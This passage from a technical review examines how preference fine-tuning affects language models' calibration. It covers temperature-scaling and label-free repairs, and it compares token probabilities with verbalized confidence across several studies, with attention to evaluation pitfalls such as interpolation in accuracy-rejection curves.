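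That can happen with a reward model trained on comparisons. Developers usually fit the difference between two rewards to the log-odds that people prefer one reply to the other. Suppose people always prefer the right answer, and the reward model knows no more about the questions than the base model. In the example it would learn that people prefer A 70% of the time, so the rewards would differ by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, which is also the base model's logprob difference. The result of training is then

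$$\pi^*(o) \propto \pi_0(o)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 2/3$, the power is 2.5, so A's probability rises from 0.70 to 0.89. A temperature of 2.5 restores the original probabilities exactly.

With a reward of 1 or 0 for each answer, the match is only approximate. This table assumes two options, a calibrated starting model and a $\beta$ of 0.3:

| Starting confidence | After training | Temperature that restores it | After a temperature of 2.5 |
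|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.745 | 2.64 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 0.898 | 2.57 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.967 | 2.44 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.992 | 2.21 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 0.9996 | 1.71 | 0.96 |

No single temperature exactly restores the original confidence in every row, but 2.5 brings each one within 0.03 of its original value. Adjusting the temperature, as Kadavath and colleagues did, can therefore largely correct the confidences even when training has not simply changed the temperature.

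The approximation is worse for unlikely options. For example, four options that start with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 have 0.55, 0.28, 0.13 and 0.05 after the same training and correction. The leading option's probability is only slightly too low, but the least likely option's is five times too high. Very little of this error would show up in a study that scores only the chosen option, and more would show up if the study scored all four.

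Temperature scaling can't correct for rewards unrelated to correctness. Suppose a base model gives A and B 0.50 each, and raters slightly prefer the style of A, which adds 0.1 to its reward. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, A's probability rises to 0.73. No finite temperature can bring it back to 0.50, because temperature scaling leaves unequal probabilities unequal. A preference for a particular letter would cause the same problem.

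### Writing an answer and believing it

Some researchers argue that high token probabilities after fine-tuning shouldn't count as overconfidence. By analogy, a forecaster who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, but may only say "rain" or "dry", should say "rain" every time. Anyone who treated the frequency of that word as the forecaster's confidence would record 100% and wrongly judge the forecaster overconfident.

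The same could be true of a fine-tuned model that writes B with a probability of 0.99. In a base model, the probability of writing an answer is also a prediction of how often that answer follows such a question. Reward training turns that probability into a choice about what to write. A model that always gives the most likely answer is better for a user who wants one letter, because in the example it is right 70% of the time instead of 58%.

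This is a good reason not to conclude from ECE alone that fine-tuning has destroyed a model's information about its own errors. The loss of calibration still does harm, because people who use token probabilities to decide which answers to check get numbers that are too high. The argument also assumes that the reward depends on correctness. If raters reward replies for sounding certain or for agreeing with them, the probabilities will shift for reasons other than correctness, and an outsider who sees only the token probabilities can't easily tell which kind of reward caused the shift.

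The argument can be tested. If fine-tuning has only exaggerated a model's probabilities, the model's right answers should still have higher confidence than its wrong ones. In the two-option table above, every confidence rises but the order stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change.

### Miscalibrated but still informative

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested the calibration of 15 models fine-tuned for chat on multiple-choice questions. They used the highest option probability as the model's confidence. The models were consistently miscalibrated, but in those that did well on the questions, wrong answers had lower confidence than right ones.

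Plaut and colleagues found that more accurate models were also better at separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence, but that accuracy did not correlate with calibration error. They expect later models to get better at this separation but not at calibration, as long as developers keep fine-tuning them in the same way. They also showed that letting a model decline to answer when its confidence was below a threshold improved its results. Choosing the threshold took only a small amount of labelled data.

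Closed models show similar separation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports these results:

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | MMLU, 14,042 questions | 51% | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | MMLU, 14,042 questions | 63% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | TriviaQA, 5,000 short-answer questions | 85% | 0.85 |

The more accurate models again have the higher AUROC, though GPT-4o answered different questions in a different format. The researchers also left out the 8.7% of GPT-3.5's answers that were incomplete, so its figure may not hold for all its replies. AUROC, like ECE, depends on which questions a study uses. On a smaller set of 336 TriviaQA questions, chosen to spread evenly over GPT-4o's range of confidence, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63% and its AUROC to 0.78.

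If fine-tuning exaggerates confidence enough, rounding can hide the differences between answers from an API user. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, starting confidences of 0.90 and 0.99 become 0.99996 and 0.9999994. The exact values keep their order, but their logprobs would both be zero when rounded to four decimal places. Two answers with different risks of error would then look the same, and AUROC computed from the rounded logprobs would fall.

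### Base and tuned models side by side

Measuring the effect of fine-tuning on calibration directly requires comparing the same model before and after, and open-weight developers often publish both versions. As noted earlier, Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.017 on MMLU as a base model, with the better way of tokenizing the space, and about 0.20 after instruction tuning.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* makes a much broader comparison, but it measures confidence as the share of sampled replies with the same meaning, not as a token probability. The models ranged from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and included the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. Base and instruction-tuned versions answered questions from four datasets in a single word, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning. Only the base models were reliably well calibrated, and only when they answered in a single word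 or a full sentence.

Instruction-tuned models were less reliable than base models even when they answered in one word, so answer style can't explain the damage to calibration, and the problem isn't limited to letter tokens. If fine-tuning had only changed how models word their answers, grouping replies by meaning should have removed most of the effect.

#### Supervised training and preference training

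Instruction tuning often has two stages, which in theory affect calibration differently. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example replies with the same log loss as next-token training. This loss still favours calibrated probabilities on questions like those in the examples, though a model can become overconfident if it sees a small set of examples so often that it memorises them.

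For each pair of replies, the DPO loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. In the two-option example, if people prefer A in 70% of the pairs, the best solution with a $\beta$ of 0.1 raises the starting probabilities to the 11th power and rescales them to sum to 1. A's probability goes from 0.70 to 0.9999. If every pair in the data favours A, the loss has no minimum, and A's probability keeps rising until training ends.

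The abstract of *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* attributes the worse calibration to reinforcement-learning instruction tuning. That fits the prediction, but the evidence should come from measuring the same model after each training stage. Comparing a base model with a finished chat model combines the effects of SFT and preference fine-tuning. Researchers can separate these effects with any open model whose developer publishes checkpoints after SFT and after DPO or PPO.

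#### Where the two versions part

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can convert each layer's output into a provisional prediction. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version on MMLU, and measured how far apart the two models' predictions were at every layer.

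When both models chose the same option, their predictions stayed close through most of the layers, but the tuned model ended with higher confidence. This is consistent with tuning exaggerating the model's confidence without adding new reasoning. When they chose different options, their predictions were close in the early layers and then separated sharply at one point. Adjusting the temperature can't reverse the second kind of change, because it never alters which option is most likely.

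The tuned models that Luo and colleagues tested had large calibration errors before any correction, with an ECE of 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.167 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.238 for Gemma-3-27B. The largest model had the largest error, but the three come from different developers, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size.

#### Keeping the comparison fair

Researchers normally give a base model plain text and a chat model its chat template, and this difference in format can itself affect ECE. Running the tuned model with both the base model's exact prompt and its own template shows how much of the before-and-after difference comes from the format.

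It also helps to report several measures for both versions, because different causes leave different traces:

| Change after fine-tuning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Confidence rises, AUROC stays the same, a temperature repairs ECE | The model exaggerates its earlier preferences |
| Confidence rises and AUROC falls | The probabilities have lost information, or rounding has hidden it |
| Accuracy falls while confidence stays the same | The model has become worse at the questions |
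| The letters' total probability falls | The model wants to begin its reply differently |

The last row concerns a fault in the measurement, and a raw score would register it as a large change in calibration.

The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were trained partly with reinforcement learning, but in Müller and colleagues' tests they were calibrated no worse than the related base models.

### GPT-4 on medical questions

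The medical study described earlier seems to conflict most with OpenAI's plots. In that study, 93% of the answers to which GPT-4 assigned a probability of about 0.96 were right, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's probability was about 0.03 higher than its accuracy, which doesn't look like serious damage to its calibration.

Nori and colleagues tested the calibration of the fine-tuned version of GPT-4. They call the publicly released model, without vision, "GPT-4" and the base model "GPT-4-base", and their calibration plot covers GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The plot uses the probability of the selected option on two sets of practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, one with 2,173 questions and the other with 376.

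Both results can be true. The 0.96 figure describes one group of confident answers, while ECE averages over all answers. GPT-4 was right on about 84 to 87% of the medical questions overall, which leaves little room for overconfidence among its most confident answers. The two tests also used different questions and scored different options. Most importantly, there is no calibration plot for the base model, so the medical result can't show whether fine-tuning made calibration worse. A model can lose some calibration and still be calibrated well enough to be useful.

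GPT-3.5's result is worse than the gap of 0.41 suggests. It was right on 49 to 59% of the questions overall, depending on the question set and the prompt, so its answers at 0.96 confidence were hardly more accurate than its average answer. The same model family had an AUROC of 0.78 on MMLU, so its confidence was informative there but apparently close to useless on this exam.

Nori and colleagues suggest that calibration may improve with scale, but they compare two models that differ in training data and methods as well as size. Plaut and colleagues found no link between accuracy and calibration error across 15 chat models, which is stronger evidence that more accurate models aren't automatically better calibrated.

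### Repairing a tuned model

If exaggeration is most of the problem, a single temperature should remove most of the error. The results of Luo and colleagues support this for newer models. Their method finds the temperature without an answer key by using the base model as a reference. An earlier method, DACA, uses only questions where the base and tuned models choose the same option, and picks the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's. Matching the probabilities on the other questions would make the tuned model underconfident, because its confidence in its answer would be lowered to match the probability the base model gives to an option it didn't choose.

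Luo and colleagues keep those questions but use them differently. They measure how evenly the tuned model's support for its answer is spread over the layers after the two versions separate, and choose a temperature that also brings this spread closer to the base model's. These are the ECEs:

| Tuned model | No correction | DACA | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 |
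| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 |

Ordinary temperature scaling with labelled answers did better, with errors of 0.015 for Llama and 0.023 for Qwen. The label-free method removed 73 to 86% of the error, but it needs the weights of both versions of the model, so someone with only API access still needs labelled questions.

A single temperature may be too crude for a model that answers many kinds of question. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predict a separate temperature for each token from its features, using a predictor fitted on an ordinary supervised fine-tuning dataset. They do this because RLHF shifts calibration by different amounts in different places. The two-option table shows such variation, with ideal temperatures ranging from 1.71 to 2.64. They report improvements of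 more than 10 to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks, without losing the gains from RLHF.

#### Repair by further training

Developers can also train the model again. The simplest way is to add labelled multiple-choice questions and apply log loss to the correct letter, which restores the incentive that reward maximisation removed. How much it restores depends on the balance between the two. Suppose training maximises the average reward in the two-option example minus $w$ times the log loss, with no other penalty:

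| Weight on log loss, $w$ | Probability of A after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.77 |
| Log loss alone | 0.70 |

Any reward for correct answers leaves the model somewhat overconfident. To remove this overconfidence completely, a developer would have to stop rewarding the model's choice of answer letter or finish training with a stage that uses only log loss.

Unlike temperature scaling, further training can change the model's answers as well as its confidence, and the model may memorise the labelled questions. A fair test therefore uses new questions, preferably in subjects that the training didn't cover, and checks that the model still follows instructions as well as before. ECE could fall on the training subjects just because the model has learned more of the answers.

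Another approach is to leave the token probabilities unchanged and ask the model to state its confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidence was much better calibrated, even after temperature scaling.

### Closed models of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's 2023 plots compare calibration before and after preference fine-tuning, but there is no well-known equivalent for a newer closed model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on nine recent models and found no calibration figures. They didn't cover every developer, so another developer could have published such a comparison.

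Outsiders can't determine whether fine-tuning still harms the calibration of the newest closed models, or by how much. They can measure a released model's calibration if its API returns logprobs, but they would also need to test its base model on the same questions, because the base model might have had a high ECE too. The developers could answer the question by publishing two plots like the ones OpenAI published for GPT-4.

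## Comparing token probabilities with verbalized confidence

*Just Ask for Calibration* is the best-known evidence that verbalized confidence can be better calibrated than a model's own probabilities. But the researchers estimated those probabilities by sampling replies, not by reading log-probabilities from an API. Later studies compare verbalized confidence with other scores, and in several of them the other score performs better.

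### What the 2023 study compared

The study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat. The models gave short answers in their own words to 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science questions from SciQ and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 then judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

In the simplest prompt, the researchers asked the model for only its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was correct. In other prompts, they asked for two or four guesses, each with its own probability, and kept the guess with the highest probability.

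To estimate the probability of an answer without verbalized confidence, the researchers asked each question 10 times, grouped replies that meant the same, and used the most common answer's share of the replies as the estimate. An estimate from so few replies has the sampling error described earlier, although using 20 didn't meaningfully improve GPT-3.5's calibration. Because replies are grouped by meaning, the share also differs from a token probability, which is split between alternative wordings.

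These are the ECEs for two of the models, before and after temperature scaling:

| Model and dataset | Sampled share | One guess | Four guesses | Sampled share, scaled | One guess, scaled | Four guesses, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.097 | 0.076 | 0.057 |
| GPT-3.5, SciQ | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 | 0.180 | 0.084 | 0.051 |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 | 0.317 | 0.256 | 0.189 |
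| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.165 | 0.084 | 0.059 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 | 0.334 | 0.156 | 0.144 |

According to the abstract, verbalized confidence often reduces ECE by a relative 50%. With one guess and no scaling, the reduction is that large only on TriviaQA, and it is less than 10% on SciQ. Asking for four guesses reduces ECE by 47 to 75%. The researchers compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

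Temperature scaling changes the size of the advantage but not its direction. The researchers fitted the temperature on one fifth of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this for each fifth. For GPT-3.5, the single guess's advantage over the sampled share fell from 0.072 to 0.021 on TriviaQA and rose from 0.022 to 0.096 on SciQ.

The scaled results may be unfair to token probabilities. If all 10 replies agree, the sampled share is exactly 1 and every alternative has 0, so temperature scaling cannot change it, although it can lower a verbalized confidence of 0.95. Token probabilities are rarely exactly 1, so scaling might have helped them more than it helped the sampled shares.

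For the Claude models, the researchers kept the default `top_p` of 0.7, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. A token with a probability of 0.75 would appear in every reply, so the share of sampled replies that give an answer overstates Claude's confidence in it. Even so, before scaling, the confidence Claude 1 stated for a single guess had a higher ECE than the sampled share on SciQ (0.265 against 0.216) and TruthfulQA (0.440 against 0.432).

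The researchers also let models express confidence with a phrase such as "likely" instead of a number. For GPT-4 on SciQ, ECE was 0.148 when they converted each phrase to a probability using a survey of 123 people, and 0.028 when they used the model's accuracy on other questions where it chose that phrase. Much of the error with the survey-based probabilities therefore came from the conversion.

### Agreement between replies on reasoning tasks

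*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested five models on arithmetic, commonsense, law, ethics and other tasks. When simply asked for an answer and a confidence level, GPT-4 had an average ECE of 0.180 and an AUROC of 0.627, compared with 0.377 and 0.551 for GPT-3.5. Most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. In one of their examples, GPT-4 reasoned through school maths problems, gave every answer 100% confidence and got 93.6% of them right. Its ECE was only 0.064, although its confidence was the same for right and wrong answers.

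Xiong and colleagues also measured agreement between replies. These are GPT-3.5's averages over five datasets:

| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One verbalized confidence after reasoning | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| Several guesses with probabilities, in one reply | 0.178 | 0.652 |
| Share of five reasoned replies that agree | 0.187 | 0.730 |

Agreement among sampled answers was clearly better than a single verbalized confidence. But asking for several guesses in one reply gave a similar ECE, which fits the results of *Just Ask for Calibration*. Sampling was better than several guesses only at ranking answers. The comparison isn't exact, because the methods can produce different answers and so differ in accuracy.

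Xiong and colleagues also compared their methods with three that use internal information such as token likelihoods. The three did better, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522. Xiong and colleagues call this margin narrow, but 0.522 is barely better than chance (0.5), so most of the ability to rank answers in that comparison came from the internal information.

### Log-probabilities from a closed model

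Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* They used token probabilities from OpenAI's API for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, and also tested two open models. The prompt asked for a short answer followed by "certain" or "uncertain". Their token score was the average negative logprob of the answer's tokens, which ranks answers in the same order as the length-corrected score.

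They measured alignment, which is the share of answers that were either certain and right or uncertain and wrong. To turn the token score into the same two categories, they used a fifth of the questions to find the threshold with the highest alignment. These are the results on Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google searches:

| Model | Accuracy | Verbalized alignment | Token alignment | Alignment if every answer is "uncertain" |
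|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30% | 45% | 73% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 63% | 72% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 40% | 52% | 66% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42% | 53% | 67% | 58% |

The last column is one minus the accuracy, which a researcher could reach without any token information by setting a threshold that no answer passes. For the open models, the token score was only 2 or 3 points better than this baseline, so most of its lead over verbalized confidence came from the tuned threshold. For the OpenAI models, it was about 6 and 10 points better than the baseline.

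A test on celebrities' parents gives stronger evidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 58% of the time, and its alignment was 77% with the token score and 62% with verbalized confidence. The token score also correlated more strongly with correctness (0.58 against 0.18), a comparison that needs no threshold. It had the higher correlation on six of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

A choice between two words can't express small differences in confidence, which puts it at a disadvantage in any test of ranking. A numerical verbalized confidence might have done better. Ni and colleagues also didn't measure ECE, so their results don't contradict a claim that verbalized confidence is better calibrated.

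### Newer comparisons

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tests GPT-4o and Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen models. Verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for a confidence score that the researchers had already calibrated. They then calibrated the verbalized confidence with isotonic regression, which uses labelled answers to estimate the model's accuracy at each confidence level and never assigns a lower accuracy to a higher confidence. Its ECE fell to between 0.005 and 0.032. The original difference was therefore mainly due to calibrating only one of the two scores.

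Kim and Kang tested small open models with the single-guess prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration*, using that study's three datasets and MMLU. Verbalized confidence had an average ECE of 0.433, compared with about 0.30 for the token score. However, changing the scoring context reversed which signal was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 settings.

They also tested whether models could judge answers the researchers supplied. They put an answer after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. The model's confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it was biased towards the model's own wrong answers. For these models, verbalized confidence is weak evidence of whether a particular answer is correct.

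In machine translation, neither signal was clearly better at finding errors. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, asked two open models for their confidence in each word or token of a translation, and compared it with human annotations of errors. The average F1 score, which rewards finding errors without flagging correct text, was only 0.10 to 0.17 for every method. These are some of their average ECEs:

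| Source of the confidence | Aya 23 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Number for each word | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Phrase for each word, such as "fairly certain" | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Phrases did much better than numbers, and entropy did best. Translation is a hard case for token probabilities because a model may split its probability between two good synonyms.

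### When a model uses only eight confidence values

In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B gave only eight different verbalized confidence values for 872 film reviews. It gave exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. Across four classification datasets, its five most common values made up 92% of its verbalized confidences, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a similar pattern.

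Newer training doesn't necessarily fix this. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled replies to maths problems from three open reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the replies had a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for miscalibration lowered one model's ECE but didn't raise its AUROC.

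When confidence scores take few distinct values, users have few thresholds to choose from. On the film reviews, one threshold rejected 23.6% of Qwen's answers and left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next rejected 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate, so a user who wanted at least 98% accuracy had to use that one.

#### How interpolation reversed the ranking

An accuracy-rejection curve shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as the user rejects more of the least confident ones. The area under it (AUARC) is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. When a model uses only a few confidence values, the curve has only a few points, and the area depends on how the researcher interpolates between them. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy constant until the next threshold.

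Suppose a model gives 60 answers a confidence of 1.00 and 40 answers a lower confidence, and that 80% of the first group and 50% of the second are right. The accuracy is 0.68 with no rejections and 0.80 after rejecting the lower group. By convention, the accuracy-rejection curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when the user has rejected everything. Linear interpolation therefore assumes that accuracy rises steadily from 0.80 to 1 as the user rejects the remaining 60 answers, even though they all have the same confidence. It gives an area under the curve of 0.84, compared with 0.75 for stepwise interpolation.

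A user could also reject tied answers at random, which would give an average accuracy of 0.77. By this standard, stepwise interpolation slightly underestimates accuracy, and linear interpolation greatly overestimates it.

These are the results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over the four datasets. Cost is relative to asking for the label alone:

| Method | AUROC | ECE | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise | Cost |
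|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random confidence | 0.482 | 0.223 | – | 0.652 | 1.0 |
| Agreement among four replies | 0.573 | 0.296 | 0.808 | 0.683 | 4.0 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.758 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Verbalized, two guesses | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.757 | 0.731 | 2.3 |
| Average of four verbalized confidences | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.741 | 0.734 | 6.8 |
| Probability of the label token | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 1.0 |
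| Digit-weighted confidence | 0.670 | 0.234 | – | 0.736 | 1.7 |

Of the five existing methods, agreement among replies ranked first with linear interpolation and last with stepwise interpolation. Verbalized confidence also fell below token probability with stepwise interpolation. The result for token probability didn't change, because it takes so many distinct values that there are almost no gaps to interpolate.

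AUROC doesn't depend on this choice, and it is higher for verbalized confidence (0.661) than for token probability (0.623). Stepwise AUARC is higher for token probability, at 0.723 against 0.713. The researchers obtained the two scores with different prompts, which may have produced different labels. AUARC rises with accuracy even if the ranking is no better, so token probability's higher AUARC could come from more accurate labels.

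The random scores contain no information about the answers, but they had a lower ECE than both token probability and verbalized confidence because those two were so overconfident. This is a good reason to recalibrate scores before comparing their ECEs.

When Qwen reasoned first, the AUROC of the label token's probability fell to 0.529, which is close to chance. Verbalized confidence stayed at 0.659.

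### Weighting the digits of a stated confidence

Merdjanovska and colleagues propose a way to combine the two signals. When a model writes "95", the API can also return the probabilities of the other digits it might have written. Their method replaces each digit with its probability-weighted average:

$$c = 10\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{tens}=d) \;+\; \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3. Its average is 8.7, which contributes 87 to the confidence. If the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, its average is 4. The confidence is 87 + 4, or 91%, although the model wrote 95%.

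The method raised the number of distinct confidence values on the film reviews from 8 to 630. To reach 98% accuracy, a user had to reject 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. The method had the highest AUARC of any method and cost the same as ordinary verbalized confidence. However, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE hardly changed, and asking for two guesses gave better results on both metrics.

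The formula treats the two digits as independent. The API returns the units digit's probabilities only for the tens digit that the model wrote, and the model might have continued differently after an 8. In the example, the true average could be anywhere from 89.8 to 92.5, so the error is at most 1.5 points. The error could be larger when the tens digit is less certain.

The formula covers two-digit numbers, so code for other models needs to handle "100" separately, or its first digit will count as 10. Some tokenizers also encode "95" as a single token, in which case the natural adaptation is to average whole numbers, weighted by probability. If the list has 95 at 0.6, 90 at 0.3 and 85 at 0.1, the confidence is 92.5%.

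### Which disagreements are real

The studies mostly measure different things:

| Study | Score compared with verbalized confidence | Task | Measure | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Just Ask for Calibration* | Share of 10 sampled replies | Short factual answers | ECE | Mostly verbalized |
| Xiong and colleagues | Share of five reasoned replies | Reasoning and professional knowledge | ECE, AUROC | Sampled share |
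| Ni and colleagues | Average logprob of the answer | Short factual answers | Alignment | Token score |
| Kim and Kang | Length-corrected answer probability | Short answers | ECE, AUROC | Token score on average ECE; AUROC depends on context |
| Marashian and colleagues | Token probability and entropy | Translation | F1, ECE | Similar on F1; entropy on ECE |
| Merdjanovska and colleagues | Probability of the label | Classification | AUROC, ECE, AUARC | Verbalized on AUROC and ECE; token on stepwise AUARC |

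Kim and Kang's results come closest to directly contradicting *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). They used the same prompt and three of the same datasets, but they read token probabilities from small models, whereas *Just Ask for Calibration* sampled replies from large ones. Some models may be better than others at stating a useful confidence. In the 2023 study, the benefit of verbalized confidence was less consistent for Llama 2 than for GPT-4.

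*Instinct vs. Reflection* compares option-normalised confidence with verbalized confidence for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on multiple-choice questions about images, and reports that the two often diverge. None of the studies in the table makes this comparison on a current closed model.

### A fair comparison

1. Get the answer and the verbalized confidence in one reply, and read the token probability from that same reply. Both scores then refer to the same answer, and one correct-or-incorrect label serves for both. *I-CALM* instead takes a majority vote over several replies and the median of each confidence, which could mix confidence in different answers when the replies disagree.
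2. Put the answer before the confidence, and ask for no reasoning if the token score is the answer letter's probability. Run the prompt without the confidence request as well, to check whether asking for confidence changes the accuracy.
3. Count the replies that contain no readable confidence. Kim and Kang dropped them, and in their worst setting they could read 89.8% of replies. *Instinct vs. Reflection* assigns a confidence of 50%. A better value is the accuracy of such replies on held-out questions. If 40% of them are right, each gets 0.40.
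4. Recalibrate both scores in the same way on the same held-out questions, then report the results before and after on the rest.
5. Report ECE and AUROC for both, with paired bootstrap intervals for the differences. Give the number of distinct values each score takes, and use stepwise interpolation for any accuracy-rejection curve.

For the fourth step, temperature scaling of all the options would use information that a single verbalized number doesn't have. A method that works on one number is fairer, such as Platt scaling:

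$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = a\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b$$

Here $c$ is the original confidence and $c'$ is the corrected one. The researcher fits $a$ and $b$ separately for each score by minimising log loss, after moving any confidence of exactly 0 or 1 slightly towards 0.5. If $a$ is positive, the correction doesn't change the order of the answers or the AUROC. Isotonic regression is more flexible, but it can give different confidences the same corrected value, so the researcher should compute AUROC from the original scores.

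Recalibration can bring ECE close to zero even for a score that gives every answer the same confidence, so the Brier score or log loss of the recalibrated scores is also worth reporting.

### Choosing a signal

For multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning, option-normalised confidence is a good first choice if the API returns logprobs. It requires no extra output and allows fine-grained thresholds, which helps someone who can check only a fixed share of the answers. It usually needs recalibration before anyone reads it as a probability.

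Verbalized confidence is more useful when the API returns no logprobs or when the model reasons before answering, since the answer token's probability may then be close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. Asking the model for two or more guesses is easy and improved verbalized confidence in several of these studies. When errors have serious consequences, sampling several reasoned replies and measuring how many agree may rank answers better, but this did badly on the classification tasks, where the four replies mostly agreed.

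A researcher with some labelled questions can combine the two signals. In Ni and colleagues' tests, the correlation between them was only 0.13 to 0.38, so one may help identify errors that the other doesn't. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that internal activity in a Gemma model just after its answer explained 38% of the variation in verbalized confidence beyond what token probabilities explained. Verbalized confidence therefore isn't just a report of the token probabilities, but this result doesn't show that the additional part predicts correctness.

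*Instinct vs. Reflection* fits a logistic regression to five inputs: the token-based confidence, the verbalized confidence, how closely the two agree, the lead of the top option over the second, and the entropy of the options. None of the weights can be negative, so a stronger signal never lowers the combined confidence. The paper reports that the combined confidence has a lower ECE than either signal alone. Some of this improvement could come from recalibration rather than from combining the signals, so a fair test would also recalibrate each signal separately on the same labelled questions.
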